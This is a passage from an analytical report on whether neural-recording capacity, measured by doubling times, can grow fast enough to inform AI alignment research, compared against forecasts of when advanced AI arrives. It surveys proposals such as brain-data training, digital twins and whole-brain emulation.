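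The doubling time affects these results more than the starting point does. Starting the electrode rows from 10,000 neurons instead of 3,000 removes 1.7 doublings, which makes their dates thirteen years earlier at 7.4 years per doubling. Using a doubling time of 3.6 years instead of 7.4 makes the date for the mouse 55 years earlier.

This sensitivity probably explains much of the wide range in the review by Urai and colleagues, who suggested in July 2021 that single-neuron recordings of whole mouse brains might arrive "between two decades and a century from now". They don't show how they calculated this, but starting from 10,000 neurons, doubling times of 1.6 and 7.4 years give a similar range of 20 to 95 years.

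A calculation published in an online discussion of neurotechnology for alignment gives much earlier dates. It starts from 10,000 neurons in 2023 and uses a doubling time of 7.4 years, with 10⁸ neurons for a mouse brain and 10¹¹ for a human one. It concludes that electrodes could record the whole mouse brain by 2030 and the whole human brain by 2104. Those premises actually give

mouse: 7.4 × log₂(10⁸/10⁴) = 7.4 × 13.3 ≈ 98 years, or about 2121

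human: 7.4 × log₂(10¹¹/10⁴) = 7.4 × 23.3 ≈ 172 years, or about 2195.

The published dates are therefore about 91 years too early. The 74 years between them are correct, since a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. The mistake is in the step from 10,000 neurons to a mouse brain. The seven years from 2023 to 2030 allow only about one doubling, to roughly 20,000 neurons. The corrected date for the mouse falls at the far end of Urai and colleagues' range.

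The formula also gives the doubling time needed to meet a deadline. For electrodes to go from recording 3,000 neurons to recording a whole mouse brain in ten years, the number of neurons recorded would have to double every 8.3 months, slightly faster than the supply of AI chips doubles. Reaching a whole human brain in ten years would require a doubling every 4.8 months, faster than training compute has grown.

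### Why the ratio is not a verdict

The ratio of seventeen or twelve to one compares doublings of neurons with doublings of operations, and nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. The ratio also depends on what one counts. The number of pairs of neurons, which matters for studying how cells vary together, doubles about twice as fast as the number of neurons, so counting pairs would halve the seventeen to about 8.5. Accounting for better algorithms would raise the ratio. If they make compute three times as effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months.

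The two series also select their data differently. The compute trend follows the largest models of their day, while the recording trends follow typical published studies, excluding small ones. Using a broader set of AI models changes the growth rate little. Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Whether a trend follows records or typical studies matters more for neural recording, where the electrode record may have doubled every four or five years and the imaging record has stalled. The capability of the best AI systems may also not follow the compute trend. GPT-5, for example, outperformed a model trained with more compute.

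Growth rates also don't measure how far away a target is, so the same rate can be adequate for one scientific aim and hopeless for another. The best recordings of *C. elegans* already cover about half of the worm's neurons, so one more doubling would complete them, and the speed at which AI companies buy chips makes little difference to that project. Recording a whole human brain is more than twenty doublings away by any electrode estimate.

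For alignment, compute growth matters through the date at which advanced AI arrives. If advanced AI is T years away, and alignment research needs recordings of N* neurons, the recordings come in time only if

D × log₂(N*/N₀) < T.

The doubling time of compute affects this condition only through T, which also depends on better algorithms and anything else that determines when such systems arrive. Recordings would also have to come early enough for researchers to analyse them and use the results.

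Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI requires 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. Developers would reach that level in 4.3 years if compute grew fivefold a year, or in 7.5 years if growth slowed to the 2.5-fold annual pace of chip supply. In the extra 3.2 years, electrode counts would grow by about half, at a doubling time of 5.2 years, and imaging counts would grow about fourfold, at a doubling time of 1.6 years. That could help a project that is already close to its target, but it would do little for one that depends on recording a whole human brain.

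## How many recorded neurons alignment research would need

Proposals for using neuroscience in alignment need very different data, so the number of recorded neurons required depends on the proposal. Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight proposals, three of which need few or no new recordings of neurons, so slow progress in neural recording hardly limits them. One would apply neuroscientists' analysis methods to the inner workings of AI models, another would build AI on mathematical models of human reasoning, and the third would train AI on a sequence of tasks modelled on evolution.

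The proposals that do rely on recordings range from a few hundred neurons to, possibly, every neuron in a human brain.

| Proposal | Recordings needed | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on brain data | Hundreds to thousands of neurons in tests so far | Available |
| Digital twins of visual areas | About 3 to 26 hours per neuron, less with pooled data | Within reach in mice and monkeys |
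| Finding the circuits behind social motives | Not worked out | Unknown |
| Whole-brain emulation | Not worked out; at most every neuron | Out of reach in mammals |

### Training AI on brain data

Most experiments of this kind have tried to fix a known weakness of image-recognition networks. An attacker can make a network label a chihuahua as a microwave by changing the image's pixels very slightly, although a person still sees the same dog. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate such images and train the network to label them correctly. This training helps, but Mineault and colleagues note that the most robust networks for one type of small picture took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

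Brains are much harder to fool in this way, so several teams have used recorded neurons to guide a network's training. A network normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Most of the teams added a second term:

total loss = labelling loss + λ × mismatch with the recorded neurons.

The mismatch measures how much the network's internal activity differs from that of neurons in an animal that saw the same images, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. One team instead built the network's first stage to work like recorded neurons.

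The table shows the four experiments that Mineault and colleagues collected. V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. The last column gives the range where a team tested several networks or attacks.

| Neurons recorded | Images shown to the animals | Test | Gain in accuracy over the same network without brain data (%) |
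|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000, mouse V1 | 5,100 | Random noise | 12.9 to 22.5 |
| 458, macaque V1 | 24,075 | Distorted images | 9.0 |
| 188, macaque IT | 2,880 | Adversarial images | 9.6 to 20.9 |
| 102, macaque V1 | 450 | Adversarial images | 18.1 to 37.1 |

All of these recordings are well within current capabilities. The table can't show whether more neurons would help, because the teams used different animals, images, networks and attacks. The largest gain came from the fewest neurons, so the method and the choice of test probably mattered more than the number of neurons.

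The comparison is also too easy because, as Mineault and colleagues caution, most of these studies compared their networks only with undefended ones. Beating an undefended network shows that brain data contain something useful, but an engineer would want to know whether using them works better than adversarial training.

Mineault and colleagues ran their own test on MNIST-1D, a set of simple computer-generated examples that is quick to train on:

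1. They trained a small network adversarially until it was robust. This "teacher" stood in for the brain.
2. They trained "student" networks on the teacher's labels. Some students also had to match the teacher's internal activity on ordinary examples.
3. They attacked the students with altered examples and measured how many they still labelled correctly.

With the smallest training set, students that learned only from labels scored 45 percent, and those that also matched the teacher's activity scored 62 percent. Adversarially trained students scored 68 percent. Adding activity matching to adversarial training raised scores by at most one percentage point, and doubling the compute could do the same. Training compute for frontier models doubles about every five months, so developers could soon match this gain by spending the extra compute on robustness.

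The teacher was also much easier to copy than a brain. The experimenters could read the activity of all three internal layers without any noise. In a second test, on small photographs, they added noise to the teacher's activity, and the benefit shrank and eventually vanished. Real recordings are always noisy, so cleaner data may help more than more neurons. Mineault and colleagues see only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust AI. They are more hopeful that understanding how brains form robust representations will inspire new defences.

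Later results also show small effects. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) trained image-recognition networks further on brain recordings from monkeys and people, then measured how well each network's internal activity predicted brain responses, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. They call this "brain alignment", which is not the same as making AI pursue what people intend. For one standard network, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at labelling images fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. More brain data gave larger gains, with no sign of levelling off. The largest gains came from functional MRI scans of people, so this approach may not require recording single neurons.

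None of these experiments tested what an AI system tries to achieve. Robust perception matters for safety, since a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whatever its goals. But an AI system with perfectly robust vision could still pursue goals nobody intended.

### Digital twins of sensory areas

A digital twin of a sensory area is a model that predicts how the area's neurons respond to images, sounds or other stimuli. Researchers can run experiments on it that would take too long in an animal, and they can look inside it for what makes biological perception robust. A twin could also help with the noise problem, because it predicts the part of each neuron's response that stays the same from trial to trial.

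A twin usually has a shared core, which turns each image into a list of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which combines those features into a predicted firing rate. A neuron's response to the same image varies randomly from one viewing to the next, so researchers judge a twin by the fraction of explainable variance it explains (FEVE). A score of 1 means that the twin predicts all of the response except this random variation.

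Mineault and colleagues combined data from ten studies and found that the score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of recording time t:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The constants a and c differ between brain areas. Extending the curves suggests that reaching a score of 0.8 would take about 3 hours of recording per neuron in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in the macaque. A single session with a Neuropixels probe lasts at most three or four hours, so recording V4 neurons for long enough would require probes that stay in place or imaging of the same cells over several days. These estimates are best cases, because in most of the studies researchers tested their models on images similar to those used for training.

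Researchers can shorten these times by pooling data. In one study, training a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice cut the recording time needed in a new mouse from 76 minutes to 16 for the same accuracy.

A good core needs far more data than a readout. In mouse V1, the constant a was about 1.13 for readouts and 0.15 for the core. On the scale inside σ, an improvement that takes twice the data for a readout takes

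2^(1.13/0.15) ≈ 185

times the data for a core. But the extra data can come from different neurons, in different animals, on different days. Digital twins therefore need many neurons in total without needing a large increase in the number recorded simultaneously. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that sessions of two or three hours are enough to model individual neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques. They consider human twins more speculative, partly because surgeons rarely place electrodes in the human visual cortex.

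### Log-linear scaling

In the middle of an S-shaped curve, each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount to the score, as Stevenson and Kording found when they added neurons to their interaction models. This is log-linear scaling:

P(n) = P(1) + b × log₂ n,

where P is the accuracy of the predictions, n is the amount of data and b is the gain per doubling. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing data.

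Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, provide numbers for an example. They combined recordings of 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. These came from 323 sessions, with an average of about 7,100 neurons per session. In one test, their model received the video a mouse was watching and the activity of 256 of its neurons, and had to predict the activity of other neurons in the same session. After training on 8 sessions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the real activity. A model of the same size trained on all 323 sessions reached 0.35. The gain per doubling is

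b = (0.35 − 0.27) / log₂(323/8) = 0.08 / 5.3 ≈ 0.015.

Another gain of 0.08 would take another fortyfold increase, to about 13,000 sessions. If researchers added 323 sessions every year, the first gain of 0.015 would take one year, the next two years and the one after that four. This calculation is rough because it uses two rounded values. The curve must also flatten eventually, because part of each neuron's activity is random.

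Laboratories could collect 13,000 sessions without recording more neurons simultaneously, by running more microscopes on more mice, much as AI companies buy more chips. They could also keep to 323 sessions and record forty times as many neurons in each. That would be about 290,000 neurons per session, fewer than the record of one million, though the record-setting microscope sampled each cell more slowly. The two datasets would contain the same number of neurons but different information, because extra sessions can add new videos and new animals, while extra neurons in the same session respond to the same videos in the same animal.

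Other studies have varied the number of stimuli or the recording time. Gokce and colleagues varied the number of images for which they had brain responses. In six datasets from monkeys and people, each doubling of the number of images improved prediction by about the same amount, without any new neurons. In two of the datasets, their fitted curves level off at about 0.8 and 0.9, so more images would eventually stop helping there.

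Longer recordings seem to help less. *iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on 500 to 7,160 hours of human and animal brain recordings, half spikes and half electrical signals from larger groups of cells. With fourteen times the data, its score rose from 0.882 to 0.914 on one test and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, and most of the gain came before 2,000 hours. One likely reason is that long recordings of the same subjects are repetitive, so new subjects and tasks may help more than extra hours.

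More computing power can't easily make up for missing recordings. Willeke and colleagues found almost no benefit from enlarging their model from 80 million to 300 million parameters. They conclude that data are the bottleneck, although recordings of 60,000 neurons from eight mice already gave good predictions. They hope larger and richer datasets will lead to sudden new abilities, as has happened with language models, but so far they have found only gradual gains.

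In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks on labelled images, without any brain data, and compared them with primates. On their fitted curves, increasing training compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP raises similarity to primate behaviour from 0.39 to 0.54. Similarity to neural activity rises only from 0.42 to 0.45, and the curve never exceeds 0.48, however much compute is used.

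For alignment, this result means that an accurate model of the brain will need recordings, because larger AI models alone won't provide one. But developers may be able to build AI that recognises objects as people do by scaling up ordinary training.

### The circuits behind social motives

Compassion and a sense of fairness are very different from perception. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to find out how the brain produces social motives, so that engineers could build suitable ones into AI. In *Two subsystems*, a post in his introductory series on the safety of brain-like AI, he divides the brain into two parts. More than 90 percent of it, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He calls the rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

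Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains the same idea by comparing the cortex to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or produce language. The goals such a system develops depend on the signals that guide its learning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes places the human versions of these signals in the Steering Subsystem, as innate reactions and drives that underlie compassion, friendship, norm-following and the sense of justice. They also underlie spite, which engineers would presumably leave out of an AI.

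Nobody appears to have worked out how many neurons this project would need to record, but the target is a small part of the brain. The cortex and cerebellum contain about 85 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which leaves roughly one billion for the rest, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. If genes specify these circuits, the same cell types should recur in every animal of a species, so researchers could study one type at a time and pool the results across animals.

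The project has its own difficulties, however. An innate circuit for compassion has to react when a friend is in pain, but the concepts of "friend" and "pain" belong to the part of the brain that learns, and genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent them. Finding out how the circuit becomes connected to those cells may require recording both at the same time. The hypothalamus is also at the base of the brain, far deeper than a two-photon microscope can image, so progress would depend on electrodes, whose neuron counts have grown much more slowly than those of imaging.

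Some of the necessary recordings might need only a modest number of neurons. Urai and colleagues describe a survey of about 30,000 neurons in mice that were making visual decisions. Many signals related to the animals' choices appeared in deep structures, including part of the midbrain, that earlier studies of decision-making had overlooked. Researchers can use such a survey to decide where to look, but they would still have to stimulate or silence the cells to find out what they do.

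Mineault and colleagues discuss a related proposal to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. Researchers could train artificial networks on different objectives and check which network comes to resemble the brain, or work backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. They could do part of this with behavioural data, without any neural recordings.

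### Whole-brain emulation

An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

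Emulation is attractive for alignment because an emulation might inherit human values without anyone having to understand them. Mineault and colleagues mention a workshop whose participants rated emulation as the neuroscience approach with the greatest potential impact on AI safety, but also the least feasible.

The usual plan for emulating a brain relies mainly on a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections, which researchers make from a dead brain. Researchers would use recordings from living brains to set the properties that the map doesn't determine and to test the finished model. This plan doesn't require recording every neuron, which would take many decades to achieve in mammals at past growth rates. Mineault and colleagues consider it "impractical to impossible" to measure the physiology of every cell and connection in one brain. They expect researchers to measure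 a sample of each cell type and use machine learning to assign properties to the rest.

The required sample size depends on how well researchers can infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Nobody knows which biological details matter, either. A faithful emulation may need to include hormones, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells).

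The cost of mapping neurons might be a bigger obstacle than slow recording. It has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from existing electron microscopy methods and estimate that mapping a human brain would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion.

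A cheaper alternative is an embodied digital twin, which learns from recordings and behaviour to imitate a whole animal and controls a simulated body. It wouldn't need a map of every connection. Public archives held about 3.3 million neuron-hours of animal recordings in 2024, but ten datasets made up more than 94 percent of the largest archive's total. The nine-minute film of a million mouse neurons amounts to about 160,000 neuron-hours, so a few hours of such recording would match the archives in neuron-hours. Variety is harder to obtain, and the twin needs it to learn how the animal acts in many different situations.

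The number of independent patterns in brain activity, called its dimensionality, suggests how many neurons we might need to record for such a twin. If a thousand neurons always varied together in ten patterns, recording ten well-chosen neurons could in principle be enough to infer the activity of all thousand. Mineault and colleagues estimate about 30 patterns in *C. elegans*, hundreds in zebrafish and somewhere between 10,000 and 1 million in mice. An electrode recording can't distinguish more patterns than it has neurons. If electrode recordings start at 3,000 neurons and double every 5.2 years, they would reach 10,000 neurons in 9 years and 1 million in 44.

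The estimates are lower bounds in one respect, because animals in experiments show only a small part of what they can do. They also keep growing as researchers record more cells. Doubling the number of recorded neurons raised the number of detectable patterns by 41 to 88 percent, depending on the dataset.

### Whether more neurons bring more understanding

The case for larger recordings rests on findings that nobody could have made by recording one neuron at a time, such as hippocampal replay. Urai and colleagues give another example, in which researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a medicinal leech and looked for a combination that predicted whether it would swim or crawl. The combination predicted the decision earlier than any single neuron did. The researchers also used it to identify a cell that, when stimulated, could bias the leech towards crawling.

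Simultaneous recording has also shown how brain areas communicate. In monkeys, only a few of the patterns of variation in V1's activity affect V2, the next visual area. This may allow V1 to send different signals to different areas.

The leech experiment used only 150 neurons, though, and the main question for alignment is whether recording thousands or millions more would increase understanding by a similar amount. Small animals are the best available test. Researchers have recorded about half of the neurons in *C. elegans* at once and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain, and they have had a map of the worm's connections since 1986. Urai and colleagues report that such recordings can predict an animal's behaviour quite well, but that much neural activity remains unexplained.

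One reason is that watching a brain often isn't enough to determine how it works. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings frequently fail to fix a model's parameters. A simplified model of the worm shows why. Suppose that the activity of its 300 neurons at one moment determines their activity at the next:

x(t + 1) = W x(t).

Here x lists the activity of all the neurons, and W is a table of 300 × 300 = 90,000 numbers that describe how strongly each neuron influences itself and every other neuron. If the worm's activity only combines 30 patterns, a perfect recording shows what W does to those 30 patterns. That determines 300 × 30 = 9,000 numbers and leaves the equivalent of 81,000 undetermined. Recording for longer doesn't help if the same patterns keep returning, and there are no more neurons to record.

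Many different versions of W would therefore fit the recording equally well. Their predictions would match as long as the worm behaved as it did in the experiment, but could differ widely in a new situation. This is a serious problem for alignment, because people most need to know how an AI system will behave in untested situations.

Researchers can reduce the problem by stimulating individual neurons, which pushes the brain into patterns it wouldn't produce by itself. They have begun to do this systematically in *C. elegans*. A connectome also helps because it shows which pairs of neurons have no direct connection. Most pairs have none, and their entries in W are zero. In the fruit fly, recordings had identified neurons that track the animal's heading. The connectome then let researchers work out how the circuit converts directions relative to the fly's body into directions relative to the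 world.

The failure to fully explain small animals is weaker evidence against large recordings than it seems. The worm recordings miss half the neurons, and scientists rarely have both a connectome and activity data from the same individual. They also usually lack data on the molecules that determine how strong connections are. Still, recording more neurons without stimulation or structural data probably won't be enough.

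In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, co-author of the seven-year estimate, tested neuroscience methods on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. They had its full wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors without noise, far better data than anyone has for a brain.

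They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be essential for only one of the games. Such a transistor does some elementary operation that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other transistors seemed to respond to the picture's brightness, although none was designed to represent it. The methods found real patterns in the data, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

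Jonas and Kording acknowledged one reply to their test, which is that a brain isn't a microprocessor. The chip has almost no redundancy, so removing one transistor can stop an entire program, whereas brains usually tolerate the loss of a single neuron. Many neurons also carry overlapping information, so researchers may learn more from averages and shared patterns in a brain than in a chip. Another reply is that three complicated games are a poor set of experiments. Researchers would learn much more if they could choose simple programs to run, such as one that adds two numbers.

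These replies are fair, but they imply that good experiments and theories matter at least as much as the amount of data. The microprocessor test most weakens proposals that require an explanation, such as finding the circuits behind compassion. It matters less for training AI on brain data, which can work even if nobody understands why. An emulation doesn't need a complete theory either, but someone must still decide which details to copy and check that the copy behaves correctly in new situations.

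Urai and colleagues propose a way to measure what additional neurons contribute. Researchers could take a nearly complete recording of a worm or zebrafish, discard some of the neurons and check how much worse their models become. If models based on half the neurons gave almost the same results as models based on all of them, whole-brain recording would be less urgent for larger animals. But a result in a worm might not carry over to a mouse, where millions of neurons would be missing.

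## The argument that brain recording will come too late

Because the number of recorded neurons grows so much more slowly than training compute, some people doubt that neuroscience can help with alignment in time. Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. Informing alignment takes far more recorded neurons than researchers can record today.
2. Recording will not reach that number before advanced AI arrives.
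3. Findings that come after advanced AI arrives are of no use.

Therefore, neuroscience based on recording brains can't inform alignment in time.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same project. The second premise is most obviously true of recording a whole human brain, but many proposals require far less, so the argument can succeed against some proposals and fail against others.

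*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023) reports that participants worried neurotechnology hardware might not be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours collecting ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, which they sorted into six groups. Two would use brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer, either to extract human knowledge and values or to supply a reward signal while an AI system learns. The other four were enhancing people's abilities, studying how people form values, merging human and AI thinking ("cyborgism") and emulating whole brains.

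### Which proposals need more neurons

The first premise holds for emulating mammalian brains, but not for training AI on brain data or building digital twins of visual areas, since laboratories can already record enough neurons for both. The premise is unproven for the circuits behind compassion and other social motives, because no one knows how many neurons would need to be recorded.

Some of the workshop's ideas don't require recording single neurons. In a comment under the workshop report, a reader suggested collecting coarse signals of fear or disgust from many people and using them to judge an AI system's behaviour. Developers already use feedback from other AI models for this purpose, and the reader thought human reactions might be more trustworthy. Scalp electrodes might be enough, or even a watch that measures changes in the skin. Existing technology could test the idea, but a disgust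 signal doesn't show what a person objects to, and people also feel disgust at harmless things.

Thiergart and Norman make a similar point about functional MRI. It is far too coarse to show individual neurons, but researchers have used it to reconstruct what people were seeing or the language they were processing. Methods that start with a blurred picture of the whole brain can produce useful results throughout their development, whereas a method that builds up from single connections may have to cover most of the brain before it produces an emulation.

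A defender of the argument could answer that the easier proposals are the less valuable ones. The workshop participants ranked their six groups by development time, feasibility and impact on alignment, and the groups they ranked highest for impact tended to be the ones they considered least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, because they expected it to be difficult and to have little impact. Another reader guessed that most of the interesting ideas need many precise connections to the brain, perhaps more than a million, and one of the report's authors agreed. If that is right, the first premise is true of the findings that would matter most.

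However, the rankings are weak evidence for this. Participants chose which small group to join, and each group ranked the ideas on only one measure. No one joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly filled in those ranks themselves. Six items are also too few for a correlation between two rankings to mean much. Participants also had to rank impact as if every approach were guaranteed to succeed. This favours emulation, because a perfect copy of a human brain would have human values by definition.

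The experimental results support the defender somewhat better. Training networks on today's neural recordings has made image recognition slightly more robust, but hasn't shown how to give an AI system good goals. The first premise is therefore probably true of emulation and of reading detailed values from human brains. It is false for work on perception, and nobody knows whether it's true of work on social motives, which may be more central to alignment.

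### When advanced AI might arrive

The second premise depends on a date, and forecasters' estimates of it differ by more than twenty years. They also define the milestone differently, so a date means little unless its definition is given.

Some of the earliest dates come from AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress and updates its forecasts every few months. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the group described a simple way to date it, using the same mathematics as the doubling times for neural recording. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so that u = 1 means no help, and assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put u at 2 and the doubling time of u − 1 at 5 months, and guessed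 that an automated coder corresponds to u = 20. The time left is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

which leads to about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. The inputs are soft. They rely partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their own work, and the forecasters think those employees probably overestimate it.

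Two later milestones are closer to this report's definition of advanced AI, which is AI that matches human experts at most intellectual work. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

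Three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They changed their dates mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's model, which gave the group's earliest dates, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

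Lifland and colleagues checked the new dates with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3-fold to threefold, and a value near the bottom of that range would fit the older forecast much better. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, although they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

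Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect a later date. In October 2025, their median answer to Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy on Longterm Wiki from March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, and a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project post in early September reported February 2033. The median moved by less than a year over eleven eventful months, though all these readings are older than METR's estimate. The question requires one unified system to meet several criteria. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges try to tell the system from a person by exchanging text, images and audio.

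*My AI Opinions*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. The latest of the main forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

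| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test and other tests | Median February 2033 |
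| Astral Codex Ten | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

The experts' median of 2050 in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (half of 80 percent), so their median date is later than 2050.

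Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard to build as AI that outperforms nine professionals in ten, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive about twenty years earlier. The two groups expect AI to develop differently. They also treat deliberate slowdowns differently, because since August the AI Futures Project has forecast progress at the fastest technically feasible pace.

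Recent experience favours earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. These results are a reason to give less weight to 2047 and 2050, but not to ignore them, since someone who underestimates a year of progress may still be right that the last few occupations will be very hard to automate. It is very risky to rely on a research plan that works only if advanced AI does not arrive before the late 2040s.

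### How far recording would get

At past rates, recording would grow as follows from the end of 2026 to the end of each year shown.

| Quantity and doubling time | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 7.4 years | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 5.2 years | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 25-fold |
| Information rate, 2.6 years | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 5-fold | 600-fold |
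| Neurons recorded by imaging, 1.6 years | 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 13-fold | Past the whole mouse brain |

Starting from 3,000 neurons and doubling every 5.2 years, electrode recordings would reach about 3,400 neurons by the end of 2027 and 74,000 by the end of 2050. The choice of forecast therefore matters only for projects that need between 3,400 and 74,000 neurons at once, since smaller projects would have enough under every forecast in the table and larger ones would still not have enough in 2050. The lowest estimate of the number needed to capture the patterns of activity in a mouse brain is 10,000, which electrodes would reach around 2035, after the Metaculus date but well before 2050.

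For imaging, the corresponding range is from 1.5 million neurons to all 70 million in a mouse brain. If the record started at one million and grew at the fitted rate, it would pass 13 million around the Metaculus date and reach the whole brain around 2036. However, the imaging record has hardly grown since 2021. If it stays at that level, no target above a million will be met in time, whichever forecast is right.

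The second premise is clearly true of recording whole human brains, and of recording whole mouse brains at spike resolution, since at past growth rates both would arrive after 2050. Slow, calcium-based recording of whole mouse brains would arrive in time only if advanced AI comes after the mid-2030s and imaging starts growing again.

### What could bend the curves

More money might speed up recording. If a concerted effort immediately cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which Mineault and colleagues think is possible, electrode recordings would reach 6,000 neurons by the end of 2028 instead of 3,900, and 24,000 by the end of 2032 instead of 6,700. By 2050 they would reach 12 million instead of 74,000. Faster growth takes time to compound, so a large investment would help most if AI arrives late and very little if it arrives in 2027.

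It would also take time. Thiergart and Norman point out that hardware has historically improved more slowly than software, and that implants take a long time to develop because they have to be safe, durable and compatible with living tissue. Research on people also requires ethical review and possibly new medical rules. A funder who wants results soon would probably get more from running existing microscopes on more animals, at least for projects that can pool their data.

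Workshop participants also considered whether to concentrate funding on one expensive technology, such as emulation. A single large programme might be ready sooner and might attract further investment from medicine. But if the technology proved infeasible, the alternatives would have fallen behind, and participants thought emulation was among the most uncertain approaches. Thiergart and Norman recommend exploring many approaches while so little is known about any of them. This is sensible if advanced AI is a decade or more away, but if it is only a year or two away, there is no time to explore first and concentrate later, and the best choice is whatever can produce a result from existing data.

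AI could help analyse such data. *Building AI Neuroscience* describes "AI neuroscientists", language models combined with software that manages their memory and tools. They work much like AI coding agents, but their end product is an insight from data analysis rather than a program. The May 2026 issue of *Nature* featured three AI systems of this general type, which wrote research software and tested biomedical hypotheses.

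Faster analysis shortens only part of a project. If analysis takes up a fraction p of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the project takes

(1 − p) + p/s

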